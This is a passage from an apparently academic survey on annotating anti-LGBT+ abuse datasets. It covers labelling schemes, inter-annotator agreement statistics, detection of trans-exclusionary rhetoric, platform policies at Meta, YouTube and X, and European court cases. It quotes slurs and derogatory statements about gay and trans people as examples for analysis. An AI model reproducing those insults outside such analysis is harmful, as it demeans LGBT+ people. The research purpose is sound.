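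Slurs are also hard to classify because the same word can be an insult or a friendly greeting. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system for the MultiPRIDE competition, which is devoted to telling these uses apart.

### One insult in four schemes

Suppose someone writes about a trans woman: "She calls herself a lesbian, but she's just a sick man in a dress." The table shows how annotators would probably label this post under four of the schemes, if it were translated into the right language and they followed the written rules.

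| Scheme | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Vásquez and colleagues | LGBT+phobic; transphobia; perhaps lesbophobia | That the post is an insult and not a threat |
| Bel-Enguix and colleagues | Negative, or perhaps neutral, towards "lesbian" | That the woman is trans, and that the post insults her |
| Dacon and colleagues | Toxicity and identity attack | Which identity the writer attacks |
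| Fortuna and colleagues | Trans women and perhaps lesbians, plus every category above them | That the post is an insult and not a threat |

The polarity scheme does worst here because the post never uses the word "trans". The only keyword is "lesbian", and the writer is denying that the woman is one. An annotator could reasonably conclude that the post expresses no attitude to lesbians.

The two schemes based on targets do better, but they can't distinguish an attack on one trans lesbian from an attack on trans people and lesbians as separate groups, because both posts would get the same pair of labels. The Portuguese hierarchy could solve this with a category for trans lesbians under two parents, as it has for fat women. It has no such category, presumably because no tweet in the data required one.

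McGiff and Nikolov's annotators would have to decide whether it is homophobic to deny that a trans woman is a lesbian. If they decided that it was only transphobic, they would label the post "not homophobic", the same label they give harmless tweets. Under Chakravarthi and colleagues' scheme, annotators would record that the post is derogation, which none of the four schemes in the table captures clearly. But they would have to choose between homophobic and transphobic.

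### Where counter-speech ends up

None of the schemes described in this section has a label for counter-speech. In the Mexican data, a reply that condemns homophobia is labelled "not LGBT+phobic", as is a news item about the United States lifting its ban on blood donations by gay men. In McGiff and Nikolov's scheme, the only label that fits such a reply is "not homophobic". Dacon and colleagues' labels all describe harm, so a harmless reply has no label. Detoxify may well flag a reply that repeats the abuse in order to reject it.

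Fortuna and colleagues knew that their data contained counter-speech. Their search for accounts with words like "hate speech" in their profiles also found accounts that oppose it, and the researchers kept these accounts because they repeat other users' hateful messages. This is risky in a training set because, if annotators judge the message without considering why it was repeated, the program learns to classify posts that expose hate speech as hate speech.

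The Italian corpus contains a less polite reply to a Facebook post that said God created woman so that everyone would have a mother. The reply said, with a swear word for emphasis, that a woman also has a brain and does whatever she wants with it. Its gold labels are "no" for hate speech, stereotype and irony, "absent" for offensiveness and "weak" for aggressiveness. These labels are accurate, but all they record about the rebuttal is that it's slightly aggressive.

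Three schemes have a label for support for LGBT+ people. The Italian tweets can be labelled "in favour", posts in HOMO-LAT can be labelled "positive", and *Hope vs. Hate* divides its 3,750 labelled comments on US news videos into positive, negative, neutral and irrelevant. But all three give rebuttals of abuse the same label as congratulations and Pride announcements.

### Why the datasets can't simply be merged

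The survey by Bäumler and colleagues shows how difficult it would be to combine several small datasets into a large one, even within one language. Combining them would be useful because abuse is rare and annotation is slow. They compared 28 datasets, all at least partly in English, that can be used to train multi-label hate speech classifiers. Only 11 aim to capture hate speech itself. Others cover something narrower, such as misogyny, or broader, such as toxicity. Most researchers invented their own labels, so each set of labels typically appears in only one dataset.

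The sentence "Gay people are disgusting" would get different labels in different datasets. Waseem and Hovy's dataset has the categories racism, sexism and neither, so the sentence would be "neither". Davidson and colleagues' dataset has hate speech, offensive and neither, and the sentence would presumably be hate speech. In the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, it could be labelled toxic, an insult and identity hate, but the labels wouldn't record which group it targets. ETHOS, a smaller dataset, has a label for sexual orientation. If someone pooled the four datasets to train a program, the training data would include near-identical sentences labelled "hate speech" in one place and "neither" in another.

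The datasets about LGBT+ people have the same problem. Researchers could merge them into a larger dataset by reducing all their labels to "anti-LGBT+" and "not anti-LGBT+", but this would lose the finer distinctions and could mislabel some posts, because a missing label doesn't always mean "no". McGiff and Nikolov's annotators only looked for homophobia, so a transphobic tweet they labelled "not homophobic" would become "not anti-LGBT+" in the merged data. The datasets also set different thresholds for abuse. McGiff and Nikolov count a friendly stereotype as homophobic, but it needn't count as hate speech in the Italian Facebook data.

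Splitting a broad category into narrower ones requires new annotation. Chakravarthi and colleagues' transphobic threats can be relabelled as "transphobia", but someone would have to reread the 117 transphobic tweets in the Mexican data to divide them into threats and derogation.

Bäumler and colleagues describe a partial solution called multi-task learning, in which one program trains on several datasets but gives a separate answer for each set of labels, so it can learn from all the texts without anyone having to decide that two labels mean the same thing. Five of the 24 papers on classifiers in their survey used it. The user still gets several answers, each based on a different definition.

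Merging datasets can work when annotators have answered the same question. Cignarella and colleagues added their corpus to an existing set of Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. Both had a yes-or-no label for stereotypes. Two language models trained on the combined data became better at recognising stereotypes about those three groups, even though all the added texts were about LGBT+ people.

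## How is agreement measured, and on which categories is it lowest?

The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of posts on which two annotators chose the same label. But raw agreement can be high by chance. If two people labelled the English comments in Chakravarthi and colleagues' dataset at random, using the three classes in the same proportions as the gold labels, they would agree on 89% of the comments, because almost all their labels would be "non-anti-LGBT+".

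### Correcting for chance

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the share of label pairs that differ, where each pair is two annotators' labels for the same post. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if all the labels were shuffled at random among the posts. Alpha is 1 if the annotators never disagree, 0 if they disagree as often as the shuffled labels do, and negative if they disagree more often.

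Suppose two annotators read 100 posts, decide whether each contains a threat, and differ on 6 of them. The result depends heavily on how common threats are:

| | Threats are rare | Threats are common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 2 | 47 |
| Both say no | 92 | 47 |
| They differ | 6 | 6 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Expected disagreement | 0.095 | 0.503 |
| Alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| If one says yes, how often the other does too | 40% | 94% |

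When threats are rare, the annotators give 200 labels, of which 10 are "yes" and 190 are "no". Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random differ, which is 2 × (10/200) × (190/199), or about 0.095. The annotators disagree on 6 of 100 items, so alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.095, or about 0.37. When threats are common, there are 100 labels of each kind and expected disagreement is 0.503, so the same six disagreements give an alpha of about 0.88.

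The lower figure is fair, even though the annotators agreed on 94 posts both times. In the rare case, 92 of those are posts that neither of them found threatening. When one annotator did see a threat, the other agreed only 40% of the time. An alpha of 0.37 is therefore a better guide than 94% to whether people can recognise threats.

Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's kappa use the same idea but start from agreement:

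kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss's kappa and alpha differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and uses each one's own labeling rate. If one annotator says yes to 8 posts in 100 and the other to 2, it uses 8% and 2%. Fleiss's kappa allows more annotators and pools their labels, so it would use 5% for both. In the rare case above, if the first annotator said yes to all six disputed posts, Cohen's kappa is 0.38 and Fleiss's is 0.37. Alpha also pools the labels, and on a large dataset with no missing labels it is almost identical to Fleiss's kappa. Unlike Fleiss's kappa, it can handle posts with different numbers of annotators and treat some disagreements as worse than others.

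### What counts as good agreement

Researchers usually judge kappa by a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On this scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, set a stricter standard. He recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80.

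Neither scale accounts for how common each category is, so the annotators in the example above would move from "fair" to "almost perfect" without disagreeing any less. For the same reason, *MISO-BR* (2026), which describes a Brazilian dataset on misogyny, warns that its kappa isn't comparable with values from datasets sampled differently. Its creators deliberately collected extra misogynistic comments, which lowered expected agreement to 0.50.

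### Agreement in six datasets

Three of the datasets in the comparison below need some background first.

*HODI at EVALITA 2023* (Nozza, Cignarella and colleagues, 2023) reports that three members of the Italian LGBT+ community labelled the competition's 6,000 tweets as hateful or not.

Ljubešić, Fišer and Erjavec (2019), in *The FRENK Datasets of Socially Unacceptable Discourse in Slovene and English*, collected Facebook comments on news about migrants and about LGBT+ people. Master's students in Ljubljana assigned each comment one of six types, based on whether it attacked someone's background (such as religion or sexual orientation), whether it attacked some other person or group, and whether it contained elements of violence. They also chose a target, such as LGBT+ people, organisations connected with them, journalists or another commenter. Each comment received about eight sets of labels.

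Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, had at least three annotators label each of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab for hate speech against any group. The agreement figures here come from the survey by Bäumler and colleagues.

| Dataset | What annotators decided | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakravarthi and colleagues | Category, all categories pooled | Alpha | Tamil 0.76; English 0.67; Tamil-English 0.54 |
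| Vásquez and colleagues | LGBT+phobic, not phobic or irrelevant | Fleiss's kappa | 0.43 |
| Vásquez and colleagues | Type of phobia, in phobic tweets only | Fleiss's kappa | Transphobia 0.70; lesbophobia 0.67; biphobia 0.42; gayphobia 0.32; other −0.03 |
| Nozza and colleagues | Hateful to LGBT+ people or not | Fleiss's kappa | 0.58 |
| Fortuna and colleagues | Hate speech or not (student volunteers) | Fleiss's kappa | 0.17 |
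| Fortuna and colleagues | Hate speech and its target (two annotators, 500 tweets) | Cohen's kappa | Lesbians 0.88; homophobia 0.82; trans women 0.66; any hate speech 0.57; gays 0.30 |
| Ljubešić and colleagues | Type of abuse | Alpha | Slovene: LGBT 0.50, migrants 0.50; English: LGBT 0.36, migrants 0.44 |
| Ljubešić and colleagues | Target of abuse | Alpha | Slovene: LGBT 0.51, migrants 0.53; English: LGBT 0.38, migrants 0.45 |
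| Kennedy and colleagues | Assault on human dignity; call for violence; vulgar or offensive language | Fleiss's kappa | 0.23; 0.28; 0.30 |

Most of these figures are below 0.667. Ljubešić and colleagues say agreement between their annotators is too low for even tentative conclusions, which is why they collected so many labels per comment. Combining the labels seems to help. On a subset of the Slovene comments, alpha was 0.73 between the students' most common choice of type and the professional annotators' choices.

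Nozza and colleagues call their kappa of 0.58 substantial, but it is only moderate on Landis and Koch's scale. Their annotators worked in three rounds of 2,000 tweets, with kappas of 0.54, 0.66 and 0.55, so any benefit from practice didn't last. For highlighting the hateful words, the paper reports 0.65, which is raw agreement rather than kappa and isn't corrected for chance.

The lowest agreement on a simple yes-or-no question is the 0.17 from the Portuguese student volunteers. Fortuna and colleagues attribute it to the volunteers' lack of expertise, but the instructions probably didn't help. They asked whether each tweet contained hate speech "according to your opinion" and gave only three examples. The two annotators who applied the detailed scheme reached 0.57 on whether a tweet was hate speech. The two figures are hard to compare because one of those annotators found hate speech in 49%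 of the 500 tweets, compared with 22% of the whole dataset.

### How much of the difference is rarity?

One can estimate raw agreement from a published alpha or kappa by using the proportions of the gold labels. These estimates are rough, since the annotators' own labels may have had different proportions, but they give a considerably different view of how much the annotators agreed.

Chakravarthi and colleagues report alphas of 0.76 for Tamil and 0.54 for Tamil-English, but don't say whether these refer to the three-class, five-class or seven-class version of their scheme. If they refer to the seven-class version, two annotators agreed on about 86% of the Tamil comments and 83% of the Tamil-English ones. If they refer to the three-class version, it's about 91% of both. Most of the gap between the alphas arises because "none of the above" is more common in the Tamil-English data, which raises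 the agreement expected by chance. The unstandardised spelling probably made less difference than the alphas suggest.

Ljubešić and colleagues tentatively explain their lowest results, for English comments about LGBT+ people, in the same way. Two thirds of the labels on those comments were "acceptable", and the three most common combinations of type and target made up 91% of the labels, compared with 75% to 81% in the other three sets of comments. The sets are well suited to such comparisons because they share the same scheme and sampling method. The researchers suspect that agreement was lower in English than in Slovene because the annotators were native speakers of Slovene who knew less about British news.

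The Gab data show what happens when researchers try to remove the effect of rarity. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa does this for a yes-or-no question by assuming that chance agreement is always one half, however rare "yes" is. It equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, so both halves of the worked example would score 0.88. The argument for adjusting is that ordinary kappa is "heavily influenced by the prevalence of positive cases", in the words of *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), whose creators adjusted their own figures for this reason. The adjustment has a dramatic effect on the Gab figures:

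| Label in the Gab data | Fleiss's kappa | Adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Assault on human dignity | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Call for violence | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Vulgar or offensive language | 0.30 | 0.79 |

With the adjusted kappa, agreement on calls for violence rises from poor (0.28) to almost perfect (0.97) and overtakes agreement on vulgar language. If Kennedy and colleagues used the usual formula, these values imply that pairs of annotators gave the same answer on 98.5% of posts and that only about 1% of answers were "yes". When one annotator saw a call for violence, a second would then have agreed only about 29% of the time. The ordinary kappa is therefore more useful to a platform that wants to find calls for violence.

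Pairs of annotators agreed on about 84% of the Gab posts when judging assaults on human dignity, and on about 80% of the tweets in the Italian competition data when judging hatefulness. Yet the kappa for the Italian tweets is 0.58, more than twice that for the Gab posts. The main difference is that 42% of the Italian tweets are hateful, because the researchers searched for words and events that attract abuse, whereas only about 12% of the answers on the Gab posts were "yes".

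Agreement coefficients are also unstable for rare categories. In the 500 Portuguese tweets, one annotator used the category "gays" 4 times and the other 9 times. Their kappa of 0.30 implies that they both applied it to only 2 tweets. If they had agreed on a third, kappa would have been 0.46. The kappa for trans women, 0.66, depends on 5 tweets that both annotators placed in that category. The kappa for lesbians is much more stable because the annotators used that category 59 and 53 times and agreed on 50 tweets.

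### Rarity doesn't explain everything

In the Mexican data, "transphobia" and "other" are about equally common. Kappa is 0.70 for "transphobia" but −0.03 for "other", so annotators agreed on "other" no more often than by chance. Vásquez and colleagues suspect they didn't define "other" well enough. This is a common risk with leftover categories, since annotators must decide for themselves what belongs there.

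Gayphobia applies to 84% of the phobic tweets, so "no" is the rare answer, which lowers kappa just as a rare category does. But the annotators also disagreed about it more often, with raw agreement of roughly 82%, compared with about 95% for transphobia and lesbophobia. Words such as *marica* and *puto* may be part of the reason, because people use them as general insults as well as for gay men. If one annotator calls such a tweet gayphobic and another chooses "other", agreement falls on both labels. Heterosexual annotators agreed with each other about gayphobia much more often than LGBT+ annotators did.

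Agreement on whether a Mexican tweet was phobic at all was also only moderate, at 0.43. Vásquez and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising irony, humour and the friendly use of slurs without context. One tweet with low agreement reads, in their translation, "Ah fuck they're an elf? I thought they were an asexual alien." Its gold label is "LGBT+phobic". The joke depends on the two senses of "asexual", and it is hard to tell whether it shows contempt for asexual people.

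### Is the target easier to agree on than the kind of abuse?

Some figures suggest that annotators find it easier to recognise abuse of a particular group than hate speech in general. In the Portuguese data, kappa is 0.82 for homophobia and 0.57 for any hate speech. *GMHP7k* reports a similar gap in German posts, with 0.83 for misogynistic hate speech and 0.64 for hate speech as a whole.

These results don't show that identifying the target is easy in itself. To label a tweet homophobic, the Portuguese annotators had to decide both that it was hateful and that it attacked people for their sexual orientation. Given the high score, their disputes about hatefulness must have mostly concerned other groups. The score is probably due largely to the researchers' search for slurs for lesbians, since annotators could often recognize both the target and the contempt from the same word.

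A better test of whether annotators can agree on the target would use only posts that they already accept as hateful. The second round of Mexican labelling comes close to this. Agreement was substantial on transphobia and lesbophobia but poor on gayphobia, so agreement on the target seems to depend on the group and on the words people use for it.

There is more consistent evidence that annotators find it harder to judge the kind or severity of abuse than to judge whether it is present, but most of this evidence comes from research on other subjects. In a 2018 competition on misogyny that Bäumler and colleagues include in their survey, agreement was 0.81 on whether a tweet was misogynistic and 0.45 on which of five kinds of misogyny it contained. *HateBR* (2021), which describes a dataset of Brazilian Instagram comments, reports a kappa of 0.74 for whether a comment was offensive and 0.46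 for how offensive it was.

*Annotating for Hate Speech* (Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues, 2020) reports a small experiment with 24 annotators and 15 comments from Maltese news sites, mainly about migrants. Half of the annotators decided whether each comment was hate speech under Maltese criminal law. The other half answered a series of narrower questions about the writer's attitude, its target, and how it was expressed, for example through an insult, a stereotype, sarcasm or a threat. The researchers used these answers to determine whether the comment was hate speech. Agreement, measured by kappa, was higher for the series of questions (0.69) than for the direct question (0.54).

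Within the series, annotators agreed much less on how the writer expressed a negative attitude than on the attitude itself or its target. This is relevant to the LGBT+ schemes because derogation and threats differ in how they express a negative attitude. But the finding comes from only 15 comments, three of which the researchers deliberately chose for their ambiguity.

The comments on news about LGBT+ people only weakly support the same pattern. Ljubešić and colleagues found slightly higher agreement on the target than on the type of abuse in both languages and on both subjects, but the largest difference was 0.03. The differences may be small partly because the two questions overlap. Anyone who considers a comment acceptable must also say that it has no target, so every dispute about whether a comment is abusive lowers agreement on both.

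When they treated the six types as steps on a scale of severity, so that confusing neighbouring types counted less than confusing distant ones, alpha rose from 0.36 to 0.44 for English comments about LGBT+ people and from 0.50 to 0.59 for Slovene ones. Many of the disagreements were therefore between types of similar severity, but even the higher figures fall short of Krippendorff's minimum.

### Comparisons that the published figures don't allow

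Annotators plausibly agree more on open abuse than on implied abuse, but none of the six datasets allows a direct test of this for LGBT+ people. Assimakopoulos and colleagues argue that implied hatred is the main reason annotators disagree. They cite an experiment in which people rated comments from 1 (not hateful at all) to 4 (very hateful) and agreed more at the two ends than in the middle. Kennedy and colleagues had annotators mark hate as explicit or implicit, but Bäumler and colleagues' summary gives no agreement figures for that label or for sexual orientation as a target. In that summary, even vulgar language, which is about as explicit as a label can be, has a kappa of only 0.30.

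The Italian competition data can't help either, because annotators gave each tweet a single label that covers insults, threats, homophobia and transphobia alike.

Chakravarthi and colleagues' scheme has the right categories for several of these comparisons. It could be used to test whether annotators agree more on threats than on derogation, or whether counter-speech and hope speech are as hard to separate as the published examples suggest. But they report only one pooled alpha for each language, which reveals almost nothing about the rare categories. A pooled alpha is an average of the alphas for the separate categories, weighted by each category's expected disagreement, which is small for rare categories.

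If the English figure of 0.67 is for the seven-class version, counter-speech, hope speech and "none of the above" make up about 88% of its weight, and homophobic and transphobic threats together make up less than 1%. The pooled figure would therefore differ by less than 0.01 between perfect agreement on threats and agreement no better than chance. If each annotator's original labels were published, anyone could calculate agreement for each category, but the result for threats would still be very uncertain because the English data contain only 16 of them.

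## When does an opinion about homosexuality or gender identity count as derogation?

Annotators can agree on what a comment means and still disagree about how to classify it. "Homosexuality is a sin" contains no irony or slang and needs no context, but people disagree about whether it is abuse or an opinion that others may dislike.

Disputed statements about homosexuality and gender identity make different kinds of claims, though any of them can also express contempt. "Homosexuality is a sin" is a religious judgment, which no evidence could refute. "Gay people are mentally ill" is a factual claim that psychiatrists rejected decades ago. "Trans women aren't women" depends on what the speaker means by "woman", and "trans women shouldn't run in women's races" proposes a rule.

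### The seven-category scheme

Chakravarthi and colleagues treat most of these statements as derogation, including "This is actually Disease" and the "genetic disorder" comment. The scheme lists "will never be full women" and the pronoun "it" as transphobic expressions. The definition of homophobic derogation includes "contempt or disapproval", so a literal reader would apply it to "Homosexuality is a sin", even if the writer said so politely.

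Presenting an opinion as an argument doesn't change whether it counts as derogation. One commenter asked whether, if homosexuality isn't wrong, people may also have sex with their parents. The annotators labelled this derogation because it compares gay relationships to incest.

The annotators' training included a video on whether being LGBT+ is normal or abnormal. This probably made their labels more consistent, but it also means that how they labeled "disease" partly reflects what the researchers taught them.

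None of the published examples is about sport, bathrooms or calling a trans woman "he". But the scheme's definition of a transphobic threat is broad and, read literally, would cover a proposal to keep trans women out of women's races.

### Detecting trans-exclusionary arguments

In *The subtle language of exclusion*, Lu and Jurgens (2022) tried to detect arguments of this kind automatically. They studied tweets by "trans-exclusionary radical feminists", or TERFs, who hold that trans women are not women. Some people with these views consider the term derogatory, and some call themselves "gender critical". Lu and Jurgens acknowledge the objection but keep the term because other researchers use it.

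Lu and Jurgens first built a classifier for accounts. Trans women and activists had compiled a block list of 13,399 accounts they considered TERF, and users on the other side had responded with a list of 17,091 "transactivists and transcultists". Lu and Jurgens used the two lists as labels and added a random sample of English-speaking users. The classifier used both what each account wrote and whom it followed, and reached an F1 of 0.93.

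Single tweets were much harder to classify. One component of the program predicted whether a tweet about gender or trans issues came from a TERF account, and it wrongly attributed about 45% of other users' tweets on the subject to TERF accounts. Knowing whom a person follows seems to help a lot, but a moderator judging one comment may not have that information.

For a second classifier, the two researchers labelled 580 tweets themselves. They counted a tweet as TERF rhetoric if it contained any of three themes: bad-faith arguments, concerns about trans women in women's sport, or the exclusion of trans women on biological grounds. A sincere argument about fairness in sport therefore gets the same label as a sneering tweet.

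Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.53, even though the annotators had designed the scheme and practised on 100 tweets. They often disagreed about what a tweet's writer meant. One tweet called gender a form of oppression that serves only the patriarchy. Its writer could have meant that only biological sex matters, or that people should be free of gender norms. After discussion, the researchers labelled 34.4% of the tweets as TERF rhetoric.

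RoBERTa, a language model trained on these labels, reached an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.44 for Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector, and 0.32 for random guessing. This suggests that tools built for open abuse miss much of this material, but the test set had only 58 tweets (a tenth of the 580), of which about 20 would have been TERF rhetoric. RoBERTa's advantage in recall, 0.70 to 0.43, therefore amounts to five or six tweets.

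Some of the gold labels are also debatable. One tweet labelled as TERF rhetoric complains that governments can easily sideline women's rights and doesn't mention trans people. RoBERTa classified it as harmless, which counted as an error, but many people reading the tweet alone would also call it harmless. Lu and Jurgens oppose using their programs to ban anyone automatically. They want trans people to be able to decide whom to avoid and whom to talk to.

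Other researchers have tried to separate acceptable arguments on these subjects from transphobic ones. *Beyond Fish and Bicycles* (2023), a study of women's online forums, reports that some gender-critical posts about bathrooms show "fairness and common sense" while others are transphobic. In its example of a transphobic post, the writer rejects the "opposite sex" in women's bathrooms, however well they "pass". A supporter of sex-separated bathrooms would probably call that a plain statement of the policy.

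### Meta's exception for mental illness

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, rewrote its rules on 7 January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called some restrictions on topics such as gender "out of touch with mainstream discourse", according to PolitiFact's *New Meta policy lets users call LGBTQ+ people ‘mentally ill’*.

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans insults based on protected characteristics, including sexual orientation and gender identity. Banned insults include allegations of stupidity, sexual immorality and mental illness. But Meta allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". It cites "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality" and the common joking use of words like "weird".

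The exception covers no other characteristic. Users may write that gay people are mentally ill but not that Catholics are, even though people argue about religion too. Users also may not write that gay people are stupid.

Meta also deleted its bans on denying that a protected group exists, on calling trans or non-binary people "it", and on comparing people to diseases. It kept its bans on slurs, on comparisons to animals or microbes, and on calling a group paedophiles. Meta lets users argue for excluding people from bathrooms and sports on the basis of sex or gender. It also lets them argue that gay people shouldn't be soldiers, police officers or teachers, but only on religious grounds.

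The rules also distinguish attacks on people from attacks on concepts. "Gay people are inferior" attacks people, while "homosexuality is wrong" attacks a concept, which Meta generally allows. Many real comments, including "This is actually Disease", could be either.

### Two videos before the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) deals mainly with misgendering, or referring to someone as a gender they don't identify with. The Board is an outside body that can overturn Meta's decisions about individual posts. In one video, a woman confronts a trans woman in a women's bathroom at a university, and the caption calls the trans woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". In the other, a trans girl wins a state championship race. The caption names her, although she is under 18, and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl".

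Meta left both videos up, and in April 2025 a majority of the Board upheld its decisions. All the members agreed that neither post broke the new hateful conduct rules, but they disagreed about whether the posts broke the old ban on denying that a group exists. The majority thought the captions rejected two people's gender identities without claiming that trans people don't exist. The minority thought that "who thinks he's a girl", with no qualification, treats every trans identity as a delusion. The members disagreed about this short caption even with Meta's explanations, commissioned research and 658 public comments, so annotators with less time and context can hardly be expected to agree more.

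Meta restricts misgendering under a separate bullying policy. It removes posts that misgender private individuals, but adults must report the posts themselves. This rule doesn't protect adult public figures or teenagers who have "engaged with their fame". The woman in the bathroom hadn't reported the video, so it stayed up. Meta told the Board that the caption would have violated the policy if she had.

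The majority considered the runner a voluntary public figure because she had chosen to compete in a state championship. The minority replied that a child who enters a race isn't seeking fame. The same sentence can therefore be allowed or banned depending on who reported it and how well known the target is, so a classifier that sees only the text can't apply this rule.

Neither caption explicitly alleged mental illness, so the decision didn't test that exception. The Oversight Board asked Meta to study how the January changes could harm LGBT+ people, and to stop using "transgenderism", which suggests that being trans is an ideology. Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), updated in June 2025, lists both requests as "assessing feasibility". "Transgenderism" was still in the policy in late November 2026.

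### YouTube and X

YouTube is stricter than Meta about claims of illness. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* prohibits claims that people are "physically or mentally inferior, deficient, or diseased" because they belong to a protected group. The company makes exceptions for educational content and material in the public interest, such as campaign speeches.

It is less clear how far this protects trans people. YouTube's list of protected characteristics includes "Sex, Gender, or Sexual Orientation". Archived copies examined by The Advocate show that YouTube removed the words "gender identity and expression" between 29 January and 6 February 2025. It also removed an example of hate speech that described a group's status as a mental illness in need of a cure, according to Tubefilter (2025). YouTube called these routine copy edits and said the policy hadn't changed. The advocacy group GLAAD, which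 rates platforms in its *2025 Social Media Safety Index* (2025), objects that the protection is no longer explicit. YouTube may well enforce the policy as before, but an outsider can no longer tell from the wording that "gender" includes gender identity.

X explicitly bans attacks on people for their sexual orientation or gender identity. In 2018, when it was still called Twitter, it also banned deliberate misgendering and deadnaming (using a trans person's former name). Fortune (2023) reported that the company had quietly dropped this ban. Under its *Abuse and Harassment* policy (2024), X now makes such posts less visible only "where required by local laws" and after hearing from the target.

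The table shows how each set of rules would probably apply to five statements. "Not mentioned" means that the rules described here don't address the statement directly.

| Statement | Chakravarthi and colleagues | Meta | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gay people are mentally ill" | Derogation | Allowed | Banned | Banned if it counts as an attack |
| "Homosexuality is a sin" | Derogation, if disapproval is enough | Allowed | Not mentioned | Probably allowed as criticism of a practice |
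| "Trans women aren't women" | Derogation | Probably allowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Calling a particular trans woman "he" | Probably derogation | Banned if she is a private person and reports it | Not mentioned | Less visible if local law requires it and she reports it |
| "Keep trans women out of women's sport" | A threat, read literally | Allowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Leaflets in Sweden and a comment in Iceland

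Courts have to decide whether the state may punish the speaker. In *Vejdeland and Others v. Sweden* (2012), a European Court of Human Rights case, four men challenged their convictions for distributing leaflets at a secondary school. They and three others had left about a hundred in or on pupils' lockers. The leaflets called homosexuality a "deviant sexual proclivity" and linked gay people to HIV and paedophilia.

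The men convicted over leaflets given to Swedish pupils said they had wanted a debate about the lack of objectivity in the country's schools. According to *SWEDEN*, an account of the case by the children's rights network CRIN, the Swedish Supreme Court convicted them partly because the pupils couldn't refuse the leaflets and partly because the men could have started a debate without insulting gay people as a group.

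The European court found no violation of the men's freedom of expression, even though the leaflets didn't call for violence (The Future of Free Speech, *Application Number 1813/07*). The decision was unanimous, but the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that separate opinions by five of the seven judges show some hesitation about the reasoning. In their *Joint concurring opinion* (2012), Judges Yudkivska and Villiger supported the result because they saw only a "fine line" between verbal abuse and incitement to violence.

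The European Court of Human Rights' *Lilliendahl v. Iceland* (2020) concerns an online comment, so it is closer to the material in the datasets. In 2015 an Icelandic town decided to expand teaching and counselling on LGBT+ matters in schools. Carl Jóhann Lilliendahl commented under a news article about the dispute that it was "disgusting" to indoctrinate children with how *kynvillingar*, literally "sexual deviants", copulate. The verb he used for "copulate" is one that Icelanders mainly apply to animals.

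A district court acquitted Lilliendahl. Iceland's Supreme Court convicted him two to one and fined him about €800. The dissenting judge argued that the comment was derogatory but neither urged violence nor accused anyone of a crime. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected his complaint, and the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court didn't find the fine excessive.

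The European Court of Human Rights in effect recognises three grades of speech. Some is so extreme that the speaker can't rely on freedom of expression at all. Some is protected in principle, but a state may punish it if the penalty is proportionate, and Lilliendahl's comment fell into this second grade. A state must tolerate the rest, even if it offends, shocks or disturbs. The rulings show that Sweden and Iceland were allowed to punish these speakers, but not that every country has to.

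The supreme courts of both countries separated the opinion from the insult. Lilliendahl could have opposed the lessons without calling gay people deviants. Annotators could likewise ask whether a commenter could have expressed the same opinion without the insult. This would often help, but not with "homosexuality is an illness", where the opinion itself is insulting.

The Icelandic court also ignored what Lilliendahl said about his motives and judged the words objectively. An annotation scheme that did the same would avoid some of the disputes Lu and Jurgens had over intention, but it couldn't include a category for "bad-faith" arguments.

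### Should the category be wide or narrow?

Supporters of a wide category argue that people can demean a group without using a slur. "A boy who thinks he's a girl" contains no offensive word, but it implies that a trans girl is deluded about herself. If only slurs and threats count, hostile users can avoid them and keep demeaning people. The minority on the Oversight Board argued that such language makes discrimination and violence seem more acceptable. Petitjean (2024) pointed out in a comment to the Board that several civil society groups already classify targeted misgendering as hate speech.

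The majority replied that restricting speech requires a direct link to harm, and found none for these two posts. The minority cited high rates of violence against trans people, but those figures don't show how much particular kinds of post contribute to it. All Out's *Meta*, a campaign page, reports that 92% of LGBT+ users in a survey felt less safe after Meta's changes, but campaign groups released the survey, and it measures users' feelings about the changes as a whole. Still, if the harm comes from thousands of similar posts, no single post will show a direct link, so the majority's test can't detect it.

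Supporters of a narrow category argue that people need to be able to discuss religion and public policy. Legislatures and sports bodies are deciding who may use which bathrooms and compete in which races, and they say a classifier that flags one side's position as abuse interferes in that debate. A commenter in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2024) wrote that stating a trans person's biological sex implies no "judgment or hatred". The Board's majority argued that removing such views drives people to platforms where they meet only those who agree with them.

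The minority replied that abuse also silences people, and that trans people need protection from it to take part in the debate. People can debate sport without naming a schoolgirl and calling her a boy. This seems right to the extent that the opinion can be separated from the insult.

It also exposes a weakness in Meta's exception for claims of mental illness. Meta cites political and religious discourse as the reason for the exception but doesn't require posts to be part of such discourse, so a user may call gay people mentally ill in a joke about a holiday photo. Meta could have added a condition, as it did in its rule on jobs, where an argument for excluding gay people must be religious.

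### What a label can settle

A gold label can establish whether a comment meets a written definition. "This is actually Disease" is derogation under Chakravarthi and colleagues' scheme, and a classifier that labels it that way has learned the scheme correctly. But if Meta used that classifier to decide what to remove, the same label could be a false positive, while on YouTube it would probably be correct. More accurate training on the same labels wouldn't remove this difference.

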